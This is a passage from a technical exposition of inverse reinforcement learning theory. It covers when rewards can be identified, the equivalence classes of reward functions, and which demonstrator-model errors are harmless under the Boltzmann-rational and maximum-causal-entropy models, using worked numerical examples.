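R₂(s, a, s′) = c R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + Z(s, a, s′)

for some positive number c, some potential Φ, and some Z whose average over the next states is zero for every state and action. The order in which we apply the three changes does not matter.

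The three-action world has only one possible next state, so redistribution changes nothing and shaping can only add a constant. If the first action is best and the third is worst, we can subtract the third reward from all three, then divide by the new first reward to get the form (1, x, 0). The number x determines the policy ordering. For instance, (3, 2, 1) becomes (2, 1, 0) and then (1, 0.5, 0), so it is order-equivalent to (1, 0.5, 0) but not to (1, 0.9, 0).

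The proof uses occupancy measures, which record how often a policy makes each transition, with later transitions discounted:

η(s, a, s′) = Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a, sₜ₊₁ = s′)

The return is each transition's reward times its occupancy, added up over all transitions:

J(π) = Σ η(s, a, s′) R(s, a, s′)

This splits the calculation into a part that depends only on the policy and a part that is linear in the reward. In the three-action world with γ = 0.9, a policy with action probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ has the occupancy measure (10p₁, 10p₂, 10p₃). The occupancy measures form a triangle, and each corner is a policy that always takes the same action. For a given reward, policies with the same return lie on a line across the triangle, and the lines for different returns are parallel. Under the reward (1, 0.5, 0), the line through the second corner meets the opposite side at its midpoint, the even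 mix of the first and third actions. Under (1, 0.9, 0), it meets that side at a mix with 90 per cent of the first action. The two rewards order policies differently because their lines have different slopes.

Each of the three changes preserves the ordering, as shown above. For the converse, suppose that R₁ and R₂ give the same ordering, and take a best and a worst policy. If they tie, so do all policies, and the returns under R₁ and R₂ differ by a constant. If not, consider the straight line between their occupancy measures. The set of occupancy measures is convex, so every point on the line belongs to some policy, and under both rewards the return rises at a constant rate from the worst policy to the best. Every other policy therefore ties with exactly one point on the line, and this point is the same under both rewards because the orderings agree. If the point is 70 per cent of the way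 from worst to best, the policy's return is 70 per cent of the way from the lowest to the highest return under both rewards. Hence J₂ = aJ₁ + b for some constants a > 0 and b.

Scaling R₁ by a and giving every starting state the potential −b produces a reward with exactly the same returns as R₂. It remains to show that two rewards with identical returns differ only by shaping and redistribution, which Skalse and Abate do by counting dimensions. In a world with 10 states and 4 actions, for example, a reward consists of 10 × 4 × 10 = 400 numbers.

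- A policy has three free probabilities in each state, or 30 in all. Different policies have different occupancy measures as long as they visit every state, because we can recover the policy by dividing how often it takes each action in a state by how often it visits that state. The occupancy measures therefore fill a 30-dimensional region. The region lies in a flat space that misses the origin, because the entries of every occupancy measure add up to 1/(1 − γ), so its points span 31 dimensions.
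- A change to the reward leaves every return the same only if it contributes nothing for any occupancy measure. This leaves 400 − 31 = 369 dimensions of possible changes.
- Redistribution supplies 360 of these dimensions, since for each of the 40 state-action pairs we can choose nine of the ten numbers freely. Shaping has 10 dimensions, or 9 if the average potential of the starting states has to be zero so that the returns stay the same.

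The only change that is both redistribution and shaping is the one that does nothing, so together they account for all 369 dimensions, and every possible change is a combination of the two. The same counting argument works for any number of states and actions.

The argument works only if every state is reachable, which Skalse and Abate assume throughout. The final formula does not include the distribution over starting states, because two rewards that rank policies identically from a start that can lead to every state also rank them identically from any other start. The formula does depend on the discount factor and the transition function. If γ were 0.8 in the café example, the later penalty of 10 would be worth only 8, and the bonus of 9 for entering would outweigh it.

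### Keeping only the best policies

Many more changes preserve the optimal policies. Skalse and colleagues call R₂ an optimality-preserving transformation of R₁ if we can assign each state a number ψ(s) such that

E[ R₂(s, a, s′) + γψ(s′) ] ≤ ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality exactly when the action is optimal under R₁. To build such a reward, we can choose any ψ we like. We then give each action that is optimal under R₁ an expected reward of ψ(s) − γE[ψ(s′)] and give every other action less. In the three-action world with γ = 0.9 and ψ = 10, the first action gets a reward of 1, and the others can get anything below 1. Thus (1, 0.9, 0), (1, 0, 0.5) and (1, −50, 0.99) are all optimality-preserving transformations of (1, 0.5, 0).

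They prove that two rewards are optimum-equivalent if and only if they differ by an optimality-preserving transformation. Suppose first that the rewards differ by such a transformation. Every state has at least one optimal action, so the condition implies that ψ(s) is the maximum of E[R₂(s, a, s′) + γψ(s′)] over all actions. Only the optimal value function of R₂, which gives the highest expected return available from each state, satisfies this recursion. The actions that achieve equality are therefore the optimal actions under R₂, and by assumption they are also the optimal actions under R₁. Conversely, if R₁ and R₂ have the same optimal actions, the optimal value function of R₂ satisfies the condition.

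When there are several states, a reward can have the right optimal policy and still give the wrong trade-off between mistakes in different states. Suppose it rains on half of all mornings, at random, and a commuter chooses each day between a bicycle and a bus. Taking the bus gives 2 more reward than cycling on a rainy day and 1 less on a dry day, so the optimal policy is to take the bus only when it rains. With γ = 0.9, the rainy and dry days each have a total discounted weight of 5. Always taking the bus therefore gives 5 less than the optimal policy, and always cycling gives 10 less. If taking the bus on a dry day gave 3 less reward instead of 1, the optimal policy would be the same, but always taking the bus would give 15 less than it and would be worse than always cycling.

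Call these costs gaps. The gap of an action is the difference between its optimal action value and that of the best action in the same state. We can use gaps to compare the kinds of equivalence:

| What two rewards have in common | How they may differ | What this means for the gaps |
|---|---|---|
| The same optimal action values Q∗ | Redistribution | All gaps are equal |
| The same Boltzmann-rational policy, with β fixed | Redistribution and shaping | All gaps are equal |
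| The same policy ordering | Redistribution, shaping and positive scaling | All gaps are equal up to one positive factor |
| The same optimal policies | Any optimality-preserving transformation | The same gaps are zero |

Each row allows every difference that the rows above it allow. Two rewards order policies the same way only if the factor is the same in every state. The two commuters fail this condition because their gaps are equal in rain but differ by a factor of 3 on dry days. Skalse and Abate prove that every environment has rewards that are optimum-equivalent but not order-equivalent, unless it has only one state and two actions. In that case there is at most one non-zero gap, and its size does not affect the ordering.

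### What a correct model reveals

We can now say how much each standard model reveals when the learner's assumption is right. As we saw from its log-probabilities, a Boltzmann-rational policy reveals every gap, but not how good the best action is. We can assign any value v(s) to the best action in each state, and the expected rewards that produce the observed policy are then

E[ R(s, a, s′) ] = v(s) − γE[ v(s′) ] − gap(s, a)

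Changing v changes the reward by potential shaping, with Φ equal to minus the change in v. The formula fixes only the expected reward, so we can also redistribute the reward over next states without changing its expectation. Skalse and colleagues prove that a Boltzmann-rational policy determines the reward up to potential shaping and next-state redistribution.

The maximum-causal-entropy model leaves exactly the same ambiguity. For any function ν of states, the expected rewards

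E[ R(s, a, s′) ] = α log π(a | s) + ν(s) − γE[ ν(s′) ]

produce the policy π, and ν is then its soft value function, the counterpart of the optimal value function when randomness earns a bonus. With ν = 0 and α = 1, this is the reward log π(a | s) that we used earlier to fit arbitrary behaviour. Shehab and colleagues use a version of the formula for people whose rewards change over time. There ν can be different at every time step, so they need a further assumption to choose one reward, for instance that the person's reward changes as rarely as possible.

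Two rewards therefore produce the same Boltzmann-rational policy exactly when they produce the same maximum-causal-entropy policy, even though the two models usually give different policies for the same reward. In both models, the remaining ambiguity about the reward does not affect how policies rank in the environment where the learner observed them. Shaping and redistribution leave both models' policies unchanged, so the composition rule implies that any error these models tolerate with respect to the policy ordering must amount to rescaling the reward.

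An optimal policy shows only which gaps are zero, so it determines the reward up to optimality-preserving transformations. This is enough to find the optimal policies, but usually not enough to rank the others. It is enough to rank them all if two of the three actions in the three-action world tie for best, because only one non-zero gap remains and its size doesn't affect the ordering. It is also enough if all actions are optimal in every state, because all policies then tie.

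Even the weaker result for optimal policies requires the demonstrator to take every optimal action some of the time. If the true reward is (1, 1, 0) and the demonstrator always takes the first action, we cannot tell whether the second is equally good, because the reward (1, 0.5, 0) would fit the behaviour just as well but has different optimal policies. Skalse and Abate prove that any rule that sometimes leaves out an optimal action is too ambiguous to determine the optimal policies.

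If the learner sees only trajectories instead of the whole policy, it learns nothing about states the demonstrator never visits. Skalse and colleagues find that this makes little difference for the two noisy models, because a demonstrator that takes every action some of the time eventually visits every reachable state. An optimal demonstrator may avoid much of the world, and the rewards in the places it avoids can vary widely as long as they don't make going there worthwhile.

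### Earlier results and the parallel in econometrics

Ng and Russell's characterisation for optimal demonstrators covered only rewards that depend on the state alone. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) studied the maximum-causal-entropy model with rewards that depend on the state and action, and showed that combining behaviour from several environments reduces the ambiguity. Kim and colleagues (2021) obtained results for particular classes of tasks. Skalse and colleagues added the Boltzmann-rational model and allowed the reward to depend on the next state as well. Redistribution arises only when the reward can depend on the next state. A reward that depends only on the state and action already equals its average over next states, so redistribution cannot change it.

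Economists found the same ambiguity in their model of choice with passing, unobserved preferences. This model gives the same policies as the maximum-causal-entropy model with α = 1, so the formula with ν applies to it too. Kang credits Magnac and Thesmar (2002) with the classical result on recovering rewards in this model, which assumes that the economist knows the reward of one action, called the "anchor action". If we know the expected reward of one action in every state, the formula gives one equation per state for the unknown ν. Because γ is less than 1, these equations have exactly one solution, and ν then determines the expected rewards of all the other actions.

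The anchor may be wrong, as when an economist assumes that keeping an old car brings a reward of zero every year but the reward actually falls as the car ages. The inferred reward still reproduces the observed choices, so it differs from the true reward only by shaping and redistribution. It therefore ranks all policies correctly in the environment where the economist collected the data, but may not if the environment changes.

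## The Boltzmann-rational model

A learner that correctly assumes Boltzmann rationality recovers the whole policy ordering, so the composition rule gives every error the model tolerates. If the learner needs the whole ordering, the only tolerated error is a wrong β. If it needs only the optimal policies, the demonstrator can make mistakes in almost any pattern, as long as the best actions remain the most frequent.

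### Every fully random policy fits

We call a policy fully random if it gives every action a positive probability in every state, though the probabilities need not be equal. All Boltzmann-rational policies are fully random. Conversely, whatever β we assume, every fully random policy is Boltzmann-rational for some reward. To find such a reward, we first turn the probabilities into action values:

Q∗(s, a) = log π(a | s) / β

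Putting these values into the Boltzmann formula gives back π. We then rearrange the recursion for the optimal action values to get the expected reward of each action:

R(s, a) = Q∗(s, a) − γ E[ maxₐ′ Q∗(s′, a′) ]

Suppose someone in the three-action world takes the first action 90 per cent of the time and each of the others 5 per cent. With β = 1, the action values are −0.105, −2.996 and −2.996. Since γ is 0.9, we subtract 0.9 × (−0.105) from each and get rewards of −0.011, −2.901 and −2.901. Adding a constant to make the third reward zero gives (2.89, 0, 0).

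*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that estimates a probability distribution over action values and then uses this conversion to compute the rewards. The conversion takes one step, whereas computing action values from a reward requires solving the whole planning problem.

The conversion also shows that the Boltzmann-rational model meets the coverage condition for all demonstrators except those who have an action they never take. As with the entropy model, though, a perfect fit is no evidence that the model is right.

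### Errors that preserve the policy ordering

Skalse and Abate prove that a Boltzmann-rational model with a constant β tolerates a demonstrator with respect to the policy ordering if and only if the demonstrator is also Boltzmann-rational, with a different β that may depend on the reward in any way.

We saw earlier that, by the composition rule, any such error must amount to rescaling the reward, because redistribution and shaping leave the Boltzmann-rational policy unchanged. If the altered reward t(R) multiplies R by a positive number c, which may be different for each R, it multiplies every gap by c too, so the demonstrator's policy satisfies

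π(a | s) ∝ exp(−β c gap(s, a))

This is a Boltzmann-rational policy with rationality parameter βc. Conversely, if the demonstrator's parameter for reward R is ψ(R), we can choose t(R) = (ψ(R)/β) R. Since t(R) is a positive multiple of R, it preserves the ordering, and the learner's model assigns t(R) exactly the demonstrator's policy.

For example, a learner that assumes β = 1 infers (2, 1, 0) for a demonstrator with reward (1, 0.5, 0) and β = 2, which is correct up to scale. If the stakes are ten times higher and the demonstrator concentrates harder, so that the reward is (10, 5, 0) and β is 3, the learner infers (30, 15, 0), which is also correct up to scale. The same would be true if high stakes made the demonstrator panic and β fell to 0.1.

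The scale of the inferred reward, however, depends on both how much a person cares and how reliably they choose. This is a problem if we add up several people's rewards. Suppose one person prefers plan A to plan B by 1.5, and another prefers B to A by 1. If their β values are 1 and 2, a learner that assumes β = 1 for both infers preferences of 1.5 and 2, so the total favours B instead of A. The learner orders the plans correctly for each person, but choosing a plan for both also requires the relative sizes of their preferences.

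The learner's set of candidate rewards must also include the rescaled reward. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* states this condition for a learner that limits the size of its reward parameters: the true parameters must still be within the limit after they are multiplied by the ratio of the expert's reliability to the assumed reliability.

### Why the learner's β has to be constant

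Skalse and Abate's 2023 version of this theorem allowed the learner's assumed β to depend on the reward as well. Their 2024 version requires the assumed β to be constant. Some restriction is necessary because the more general 2023 statement is false.

A model that assumes β is 1 divided by the largest gap is a counterexample. In the three-action world, it sets β = 1 for the reward (1, 0.5, 0) and β = 0.5 for (2, 1, 0), so both rewards give the probabilities 0.506, 0.307 and 0.186. Under this model, the best action is always 2.72 times as likely as the worst, unless all three are equally good. The demonstrator above with β = 2 is 7.39 times as likely to take the best action as the worst. No reward fits that policy, so coverage fails, even though the 2023 theorem implies that the model tolerates this demonstrator.

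This model tolerates no errors. Its policies determine the gaps only up to a common factor, which is exactly the information in the policy ordering. It therefore gives the same policy to all order-equivalent rewards, and we saw earlier that no error in such a model is harmless.

The 2023 proof shows that every tolerated demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational with some β, but it doesn't show the converse. To prove the converse, we have to rescale R until the learner's model produces the demonstrator's policy. This always works if β is constant, but rescaling has no effect if β is inversely proportional to the size of the reward. The general theorem holds whenever the learner's model can produce every fully random policy. For instance, it holds if the learner assumes β = 1 when the first action is best and β = 2 otherwise, because multiplying the reward by a positive number doesn't change which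 action is best.

A learner can end up with the faulty kind of model by accident if it rescales every candidate reward to run from 0 to 1 before applying a fixed β, because this in effect assumes a β that cancels the scale. This caused the error in the earlier example, where fixing both β and the scale led the learner to infer (1, 0.19, 0).

### Errors that preserve the optimal policies

Many more errors are harmless if we need only the optimal policies. Skalse and Abate prove that the Boltzmann-rational model then tolerates every other demonstrator model that satisfies two conditions for every reward:

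- The demonstrator gives every action some probability in every state.
- The most probable actions in each state are exactly the optimal ones.

If several actions tie for best, the second condition requires them to be equally probable.

This again follows from the composition rule. For each reward R, a tolerated demonstrator must follow a policy that the learner's model assigns to some reward with the same optimal actions as R. The optimal actions in such a reward have a gap of zero, and we can choose any positive gap for each of the other actions, independently in every state. The Boltzmann formula gives actions with a gap of zero the highest probability in the state and the others a lower one. By choosing the gaps, we can produce every policy that gives all actions a positive probability and whose most probable actions are exactly the optimal ones, and no others.

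The table shows what a learner with β = 1 infers from four demonstrators in the three-action world, all with the true reward (1, 0.5, 0).

| Demonstrator | Probabilities | Inferred reward | Best action correct? | Policy ordering correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational with β = 2 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | (2, 1, 0) | Yes | Yes |
| Makes a random mistake 10 per cent of the time | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | (2.89, 0, 0) | Yes | No |
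| Often takes the worst action | 0.50, 0.10, 0.40 | (0.22, −1.39, 0) | Yes | No |
| Takes the second action out of habit | 0.40, 0.45, 0.15 | (0.98, 1.10, 0) | No | No |

The third demonstrator takes the worst action four times as often as the second-best. The learner wrongly ranks the second-best action last, but it still identifies the best one. The fourth demonstrator's probabilities are closer to those of a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1, yet the learner gets the best action wrong. Whether the model tolerates an error therefore does not depend on how far the observed probabilities are from the predicted ones.

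Maximum-causal-entropy demonstrators do not always satisfy the second condition, because the action they take most often may be best only for someone who will make mistakes later. The traveller who preferred the safer road is an example.

The theorem holds for any assumed model that satisfies the two conditions and can produce every fully random policy, not just for the Boltzmann formula. For instance, a learner could assume a different β in each state. All such models lead to the same optimal policies, so a learner that needs only those policies can use whichever model is most convenient.

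The second condition sets no minimum margin, so a demonstrator can satisfy the theorem and still be of little use in practice. If the demonstrator chooses among three actions with probabilities of 34, 33 and 33 per cent, unlimited data would identify the best action. But the learner would need about 27,000 observations in that state before the difference between the first two probabilities was twice its standard error.

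### Mistakes unrelated to their cost

The demonstrator who makes a random mistake 10 per cent of the time, like the 70-per-cent demonstrator, reveals which action is best but not how much worse the others are. The learner would infer (2.89, 0, 0) whether the true reward were (1, 0.99, 0) or (1, 0.01, 0).

Let us compare always taking the second action with a mix that takes the first action 40 per cent of the time and the third 60 per cent. Under the true reward (1, 0.5, 0), with γ = 0.9, these policies return 5 and 4. Under the inferred reward, they return 0 and 11.6, so the learner prefers the worse policy. (We measure the size of this error later, when we introduce STARC distances.)

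In a world with several states, the learner also misjudges how costly a mistake in one state is compared with a mistake in another. Each time a policy takes an action that isn't optimal, it loses that action's gap, so its total shortfall from the best possible return is

J(π∗) − J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ gap(sₜ, aₜ) ]

where π∗ is an optimal policy and the expectation is over the behaviour of π. Suppose that every state has three actions, one of them optimal, and that the demonstrator makes a random mistake 10 per cent of the time in each. The learner infers a gap of 2.89 for every mistake, so it ranks policies only by how often they make mistakes, with later mistakes discounted. If the demonstrator is a driver, the learner treats choosing a slightly slower lane as no better than running a red light.

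No other assumption about the demonstrator would solve this problem, because the frequency of the mistakes does not depend on their cost.

### Reliability that varies between states

The theorem about the policy ordering lets β depend on the reward, but β must be the same in every state. People, however, are often more reliable in some situations than in others. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (2024) studies demonstrators whose reliability varies by state, though it applies the Boltzmann formula to whole paths instead of single actions.

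Suppose a clerk processes tax forms and visa forms, which arrive at random with equal probability regardless of what the clerk does. The clerk can handle each form correctly or incorrectly. A mistake lowers the reward by 1 on a tax form and by 1.5 on a visa form. The clerk has a checklist for tax forms, so β is 2 for tax forms and 1 for visa forms.

| | Tax forms | Visa forms |
|---|---|---|
| True cost of a mistake | 1 | 1.5 |
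| Clerk's β | 2 | 1 |
| Share of forms with a mistake | 12% | 18% |
| Cost inferred by a learner that assumes β = 1 | 2 | 1.5 |

The clerk makes fewer mistakes on tax forms because of the checklist, but the learner infers that those mistakes lose more reward. With γ = 0.9, each kind of form has a total discounted weight of 5. Getting every tax form wrong and every visa form right therefore loses 5, while doing the opposite loses 7.5. Under the inferred reward, the losses are 10 and 7.5, so the learner ranks the two policies in the wrong order. It still ranks handling both kinds correctly as best.

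The ranking flips whenever the clerk's β for tax forms is more than 1.5 times the β for visa forms. Making the clerk equally careful with both would prevent this, even if the clerk then made more mistakes on tax forms.

A learner can correct for variation in β if it knows only the ratio between the values. If it assumes β = 4 for tax forms and β = 2 for visa forms, it infers costs of 0.5 and 0.75. These are half the true costs, so it still ranks all policies correctly. The learner cannot infer β in each state from the same behaviour, because doubling β has exactly the same effect on the clerk's behaviour as doubling the cost of a mistake. It needs other evidence about how careful the clerk is with each kind of form.

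### A wrong β with limited data

One way to get such evidence is to give people a known reward and see how well they pursue it. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, tested this method of estimating β with simulated people in small grid worlds, where the reward depended on the colours of the squares. The simulated people gave feedback by demonstrating the task, comparing two paths or stopping a robot. Those who gave demonstrations used soft action values, as in the maximum-causal-entropy model. The learner estimated β from five pieces of feedback on each of four known rewards, then used five more to infer an unknown reward from 1,000 candidates.

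When the simulated people made many mistakes, a learner with an estimated β did much better than one that always assumed β = 1, and almost as well as one that knew the true β. Assuming too high a β did considerably more harm than assuming too low a β.

This does not contradict the theorem that a wrong β is harmless, because the theorem assumes unlimited data and lets the learner rescale the reward freely. With few observations, β also determines how strongly each choice counts as evidence. Suppose the rewards of three actions are known to be 1, 0.5 and 0 in some order, and the true reward is (1, 0.5, 0). By chance, the demonstrator takes the second action three times and the first action twice. If the learner assumes β = 1, the data favour (0.5, 1, 0) over the true reward by 1.6 to 1. If it assumes β = 10, they favour it by 148 to 1. The learner prefers the wrong reward in both cases, but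 with β = 10 it is almost certain that reward is correct.

Ghosal and colleagues prove that the probability the learner's model gives to a suboptimal choice under the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. For example, if three actions have rewards (1, 0.5, 0), the model gives the third action a probability of 19 per cent at β = 1 but only 0.6 per cent at β = 5. A learner that assumes β = 5 can get back to 19 per cent by shrinking the reward to (0.2, 0.1, 0), but a fixed list of candidate rewards may not contain that one. Ghosal and colleagues recommend a low β when a good estimate is not available.

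Estimating β also helped when the simulated people had systematic biases instead of Boltzmann-distributed mistakes. With unlimited data and no constraint on the reward's scale, changing the assumed β only multiplies the inferred reward by a constant, however the person behaves, so it cannot correct a bias. The improvement probably came from treating the biased choices as weaker evidence.

Combining different kinds of feedback can make a harmless error in β harmful. Answering a comparison is often easier than demonstrating a task, so people may have a different β for each. If the demonstrations imply rewards of (2, 1, 0) for three options and the comparisons imply (1, 0.5, 0), either result alone gives the right ordering, but a learner that assumes the same β for both will find no reward that fits all the data.

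### Actions the demonstrator never takes

Both theorems exclude demonstrators who never take some action, since a Boltzmann-rational person takes every action occasionally. With finite data, though, a learner cannot distinguish an action the demonstrator never takes from one they rarely take. An action with a probability of 1 per cent has a 37 per cent chance of not appearing in 100 observations. Algorithms therefore have to handle actions missing from the data even when the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational.

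Suppose the demonstrator always takes the first of the three actions, and an algorithm looks only for the reward that makes this data most likely. With β = 1, a reward of (5, 0, 0) gives the first action a probability of 98.7 per cent, and (10, 0, 0) gives it 99.99 per cent. A larger reward for that action always fits better, so the search has no natural end and the answer depends on when the algorithm stops.

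Limiting the size of the rewards ensures that a maximum-likelihood estimate exists, but the estimate may not be the true reward. Ghosal and colleagues state that if a person never makes mistakes, the true reward is a maximum-likelihood estimate whatever β the learner assumes. Their proof leaves out the denominator of the Boltzmann formula, and the claim is not true in general. If rewards must be between 0 and 1 and the true rewards of three actions are (1, 0.5, 0), the person always chooses the first action. At β = 1, the true reward gives that choice a probability of 51 per cent, while (1, 0, 0) gives it 58 per cent. The learner therefore infers (1, 0, 0), which identifies the best action but wrongly ranks the other two as equal.

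Bayesian algorithms use a prior, which assigns a plausibility to each possible reward function before any data is observed. Suppose each action's reward has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and β is 1. After 100 observations of the first action and none of the others, the most probable reward function puts the first action's reward 4.2 above each of the others. After 10,000 observations, the gap is 8.2. It keeps growing with more data, though the demonstrator's preferences have not changed. Bajgar and colleagues estimate a distribution over reward functions instead of only the most probable one, so a learner can account for its uncertainty about actions it never observes.

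Skalse and Abate suggest treating a missing action as a rare one. This is enough to recover the optimal policies if the demonstrator takes all the optimal actions in a state equally often and every other action less often or never.

For the policy ordering, a missing action can be much more harmful. Suppose the clerk's checklist now prevents all mistakes on tax forms, while the clerk still gets 18 per cent of visa forms wrong. After about a thousand tax forms without a mistake, an algorithm might estimate the probability of a mistake on a tax form as one in a thousand. It would then infer a penalty of 6.9 for a mistake on a tax form and 1.5 for one on a visa form, when the true penalties are 1 and 1.5. More data would make the error worse, because each additional tax form without a mistake raises the inferred penalty.

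## The maximum-causal-entropy model

A maximum-causal-entropy demonstrator uses the same softmax formula as a Boltzmann-rational one, but applies it to soft action values, which include a bonus for the randomness of the demonstrator's later actions. If the learner needs the whole policy ordering, the tolerated errors are similar for the two models, and a learner that assumes maximum causal entropy tolerates only a wrong entropy weight α. A learner that assumes either model does not tolerate a demonstrator who follows the other. If the learner needs only the optimal policies, the tolerated errors are much harder to describe for the maximum-causal-entropy model than for the Boltzmann-rational one.

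### Errors that preserve the policy ordering

Skalse and Abate prove that a maximum-causal-entropy model with a constant α tolerates a demonstrator with respect to the policy ordering if and only if the demonstrator follows the same model with a different α. The demonstrator's α may depend on the reward in any way.

We saw earlier that any error this model tolerates must amount to rescaling the reward, so the demonstrator must act as the learner would expect for some positive multiple cR of the true reward R. For cR, the learner's model maximises

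c J(π) + α E[ Σₜ γᵗ H(π(sₜ)) ]

where J is the expected return under R. Dividing by c does not change which policy is best, and turns α into α/c. The demonstrator therefore follows the entropy model with weight α/c. Conversely, if the demonstrator's weight for R is ψ(R), we choose c = α/ψ(R), and the learner infers this multiple of the true reward. (The published proof subtracts the entropy term instead of adding it and inverts the last scaling factor, but the result holds once we correct both.)

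The 2023 version of the theorem also let the learner's assumed α depend on the reward. It fails for the same reason as the Boltzmann-rational theorem, which is that a model whose α grows in proportion to the reward tolerates no errors.

Suppose a hiker chooses between a ridge and a meadow, and neither choice gives an immediate reward. On the ridge, one action gives a reward of 1 and the other, a fall, gives −100. In the meadow, both actions give 0.5. Every path then leads to the same final state, where all rewards are zero. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the optimal action values are 0.9 for choosing the ridge and 0.45 for choosing the meadow.

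With α = 1, the soft values are about 0.9 for the ridge and 1.07 for the meadow, so the hiker goes to the meadow 54 per cent of the time. We leave out the entropy bonus in the final state, which is the same for both. With α = 0.5, the soft values are 0.9 and 0.76, and the hiker goes to the ridge 57 per cent of the time. So α can change which action is most frequent, which β never does in the Boltzmann-rational model. Even so, a learner that assumes α = 1 and observes the hiker with α = 0.5 infers rewards of 2 and −200 on the ridge and 1 on the meadow, which are exactly twice the true rewards.

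The theorem requires α to be positive, because at α = 0 the demonstrator is optimal and no longer reveals how much worse the other actions are. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* excludes deterministic experts for this reason.

### Mistaking one softmax model for the other

Researchers do not always distinguish the two models. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019), for example, uses the maximum-causal-entropy model but calls its expert "Boltzmann-rational". *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) treats them as separate, each with its own set of rewards that fit a given policy. Under both models, a policy determines the reward only up to shaping and redistribution, so these two sets are either identical or have no reward in common.

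The two models are identical in a world with one state if β = 1/α, but they differ for the hiker. Suppose a learner assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 1, while the hiker follows the maximum-causal-entropy model with α = 1. The hiker goes to the meadow more often, so the learner concludes that the meadow has the higher optimal value. If the other rewards stay at their true values, the learner has to raise the meadow's reward from 0.5 to 1.19 to explain the behaviour. It then recommends the meadow, which earns half as much as the ridge.

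The same two rewards also produce the reverse error. A Boltzmann-rational hiker whose true reward for the meadow is 1.19 behaves exactly like the first hiker. A learner that assumes the entropy model infers a reward of 0.5 for the meadow, so it recommends the ridge even though the meadow is better. The table gives these two cases and two milder ones, all with α = β = 1.

| Demonstrator | Learner's model | True meadow reward | Goes to the meadow | Inferred meadow reward | Better choice | Inferred better choice |
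|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | Boltzmann | 0.5 | 54% | 1.19 | Ridge | Meadow |
| Boltzmann | Entropy | 1.19 | 54% | 0.5 | Meadow | Ridge |
| Boltzmann | Entropy | 0.5 | 39% | −0.19 | Ridge | Ridge |
| Entropy | Boltzmann | 1.19 | 69% | 1.89 | Meadow | Meadow |

In the last two rows the learner finds the right route but ranks the policies in the wrong order. In the third row, for example, it ranks going to the ridge and falling 1 per cent of the time, which returns about −0.01, above going to the meadow. It estimates that the meadow returns −0.17, but the true return is 0.45.

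The inferred reward is always off by 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. To see why, let

k(s) = −α log maxₐ π(a | s)

This is zero if the demonstrator always takes the same action in state s, and reaches its maximum of α log n if all n actions are equally likely. A Boltzmann learner with β = 1/α takes the soft action values for optimal ones. To recover the reward, it then subtracts the value of the best next action, when it should subtract the log-sum over all next actions, which is larger by k(s′). Up to shaping and redistribution, it therefore infers

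E[ R(s, a, s′) + γ k(s′) ]

The learner adds a reward for reaching states where the demonstrator's next action is hard to predict. A learner that makes the opposite mistake subtracts the same term. On the ridge k is nearly zero, and on the meadow it is 0.69. A different β would only rescale the result.

The extra term is harmless if k is the same in every state, since it then adds a constant to every reward. It is also harmless if the demonstrator's actions don't affect the next state. In general, it changes the difference between two policies' returns by at most γα log n / (1 − γ). With two actions, α = 1 and γ = 0.9, this bound is 6.2, so the learner correctly ranks any two policies whose true returns differ by more than that. With γ = 0.99, the bound rises to 69. Confusing the two models is therefore most dangerous when the horizon is long and differences in reward are small compared with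 α.

The first hiker's chance of falling from the ridge is only about 1 in 10⁴⁴, so fear of falling doesn't explain why the hiker avoids it. The hiker prefers the meadow because acting randomly there loses no reward. The earlier traveller, by contrast, often chose badly at the end of the left road and actually got more reward on the right.

In the economists' interpretation, the hiker has passing preferences that the observer cannot see. On the meadow, the hiker can follow whichever preference is stronger at the time, which adds 0.69 on average, whereas the ridge effectively offers only one option. The meadow is therefore really worth 1.19 to a hiker who will choose freely there, but only 0.5 to one whose guide chooses without knowing those preferences. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel behaviour, warns that two methods can generate the same policy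 while giving different meanings to the reward and the shocks. In this example, the route we should recommend depends on those meanings.

### Errors that preserve the optimal policies

The composition rule also gives an exact condition for the case where the learner needs only the optimal policies. For every reward R, the learner's model must assign the demonstrator's policy for R to some reward with the same optimal actions as R. Skalse and Abate found it hard to express this as an intuitive property of the demonstrator and did not state it as a theorem.

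The earlier reward log π(a | s) makes the condition more concrete. When α = 1, it fits any policy π that gives every action a positive probability. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that this reward alone is enough to calculate the difference in value between any two policies, as long as the environment stays the same. For other values of α, we multiply the reward by α, which does not change how the policies rank.

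Call −log π(a | s) the surprise of an action. It is small for actions the demonstrator takes often and large for rare ones. Maximising the inferred reward then means minimising the total expected surprise, with later surprises discounted. Apart from the requirement that the two models differ, the entropy model tolerates a demonstrator with respect to optimal policies exactly when, for every true reward,

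- the demonstrator gives every action some probability in every state, and
- the policies with the least total surprise are exactly the optimal ones.

In a short deterministic task without discounting, the second condition requires the demonstrator's most probable complete paths to be exactly the optimal ones. The Boltzmann-rational model instead requires the most probable action in each state to be optimal.

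For the first hiker, going to the ridge has a surprise of 0.78, and the next action there adds almost none because it is nearly certain. Going to the meadow has a surprise of 0.61, but either action there adds 0.69, discounted to 0.62, for a total of 1.23. The ridge route has less total surprise, so a learner with the entropy model correctly infers that it is better, even though the hiker goes to the meadow more often.

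We cannot check this condition one state at a time, so it is hard to turn into a rule about mistakes. Suppose the meadow is the better choice and the demonstrator, once there, is equally likely to take either of two actions. The learner infers that the meadow is better only if the demonstrator goes there more than 65 per cent of the time. With ten equally likely actions, the threshold would be 89 per cent. How often the demonstrator has to choose correctly depends on how predictable its later actions are, on the transition function and on the discount factor.

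The model tolerates the demonstrator if the optimal actions are the most frequent ones in each state and the most frequent action has the same probability in every state. Every optimal policy then has the smallest possible surprise at every step.

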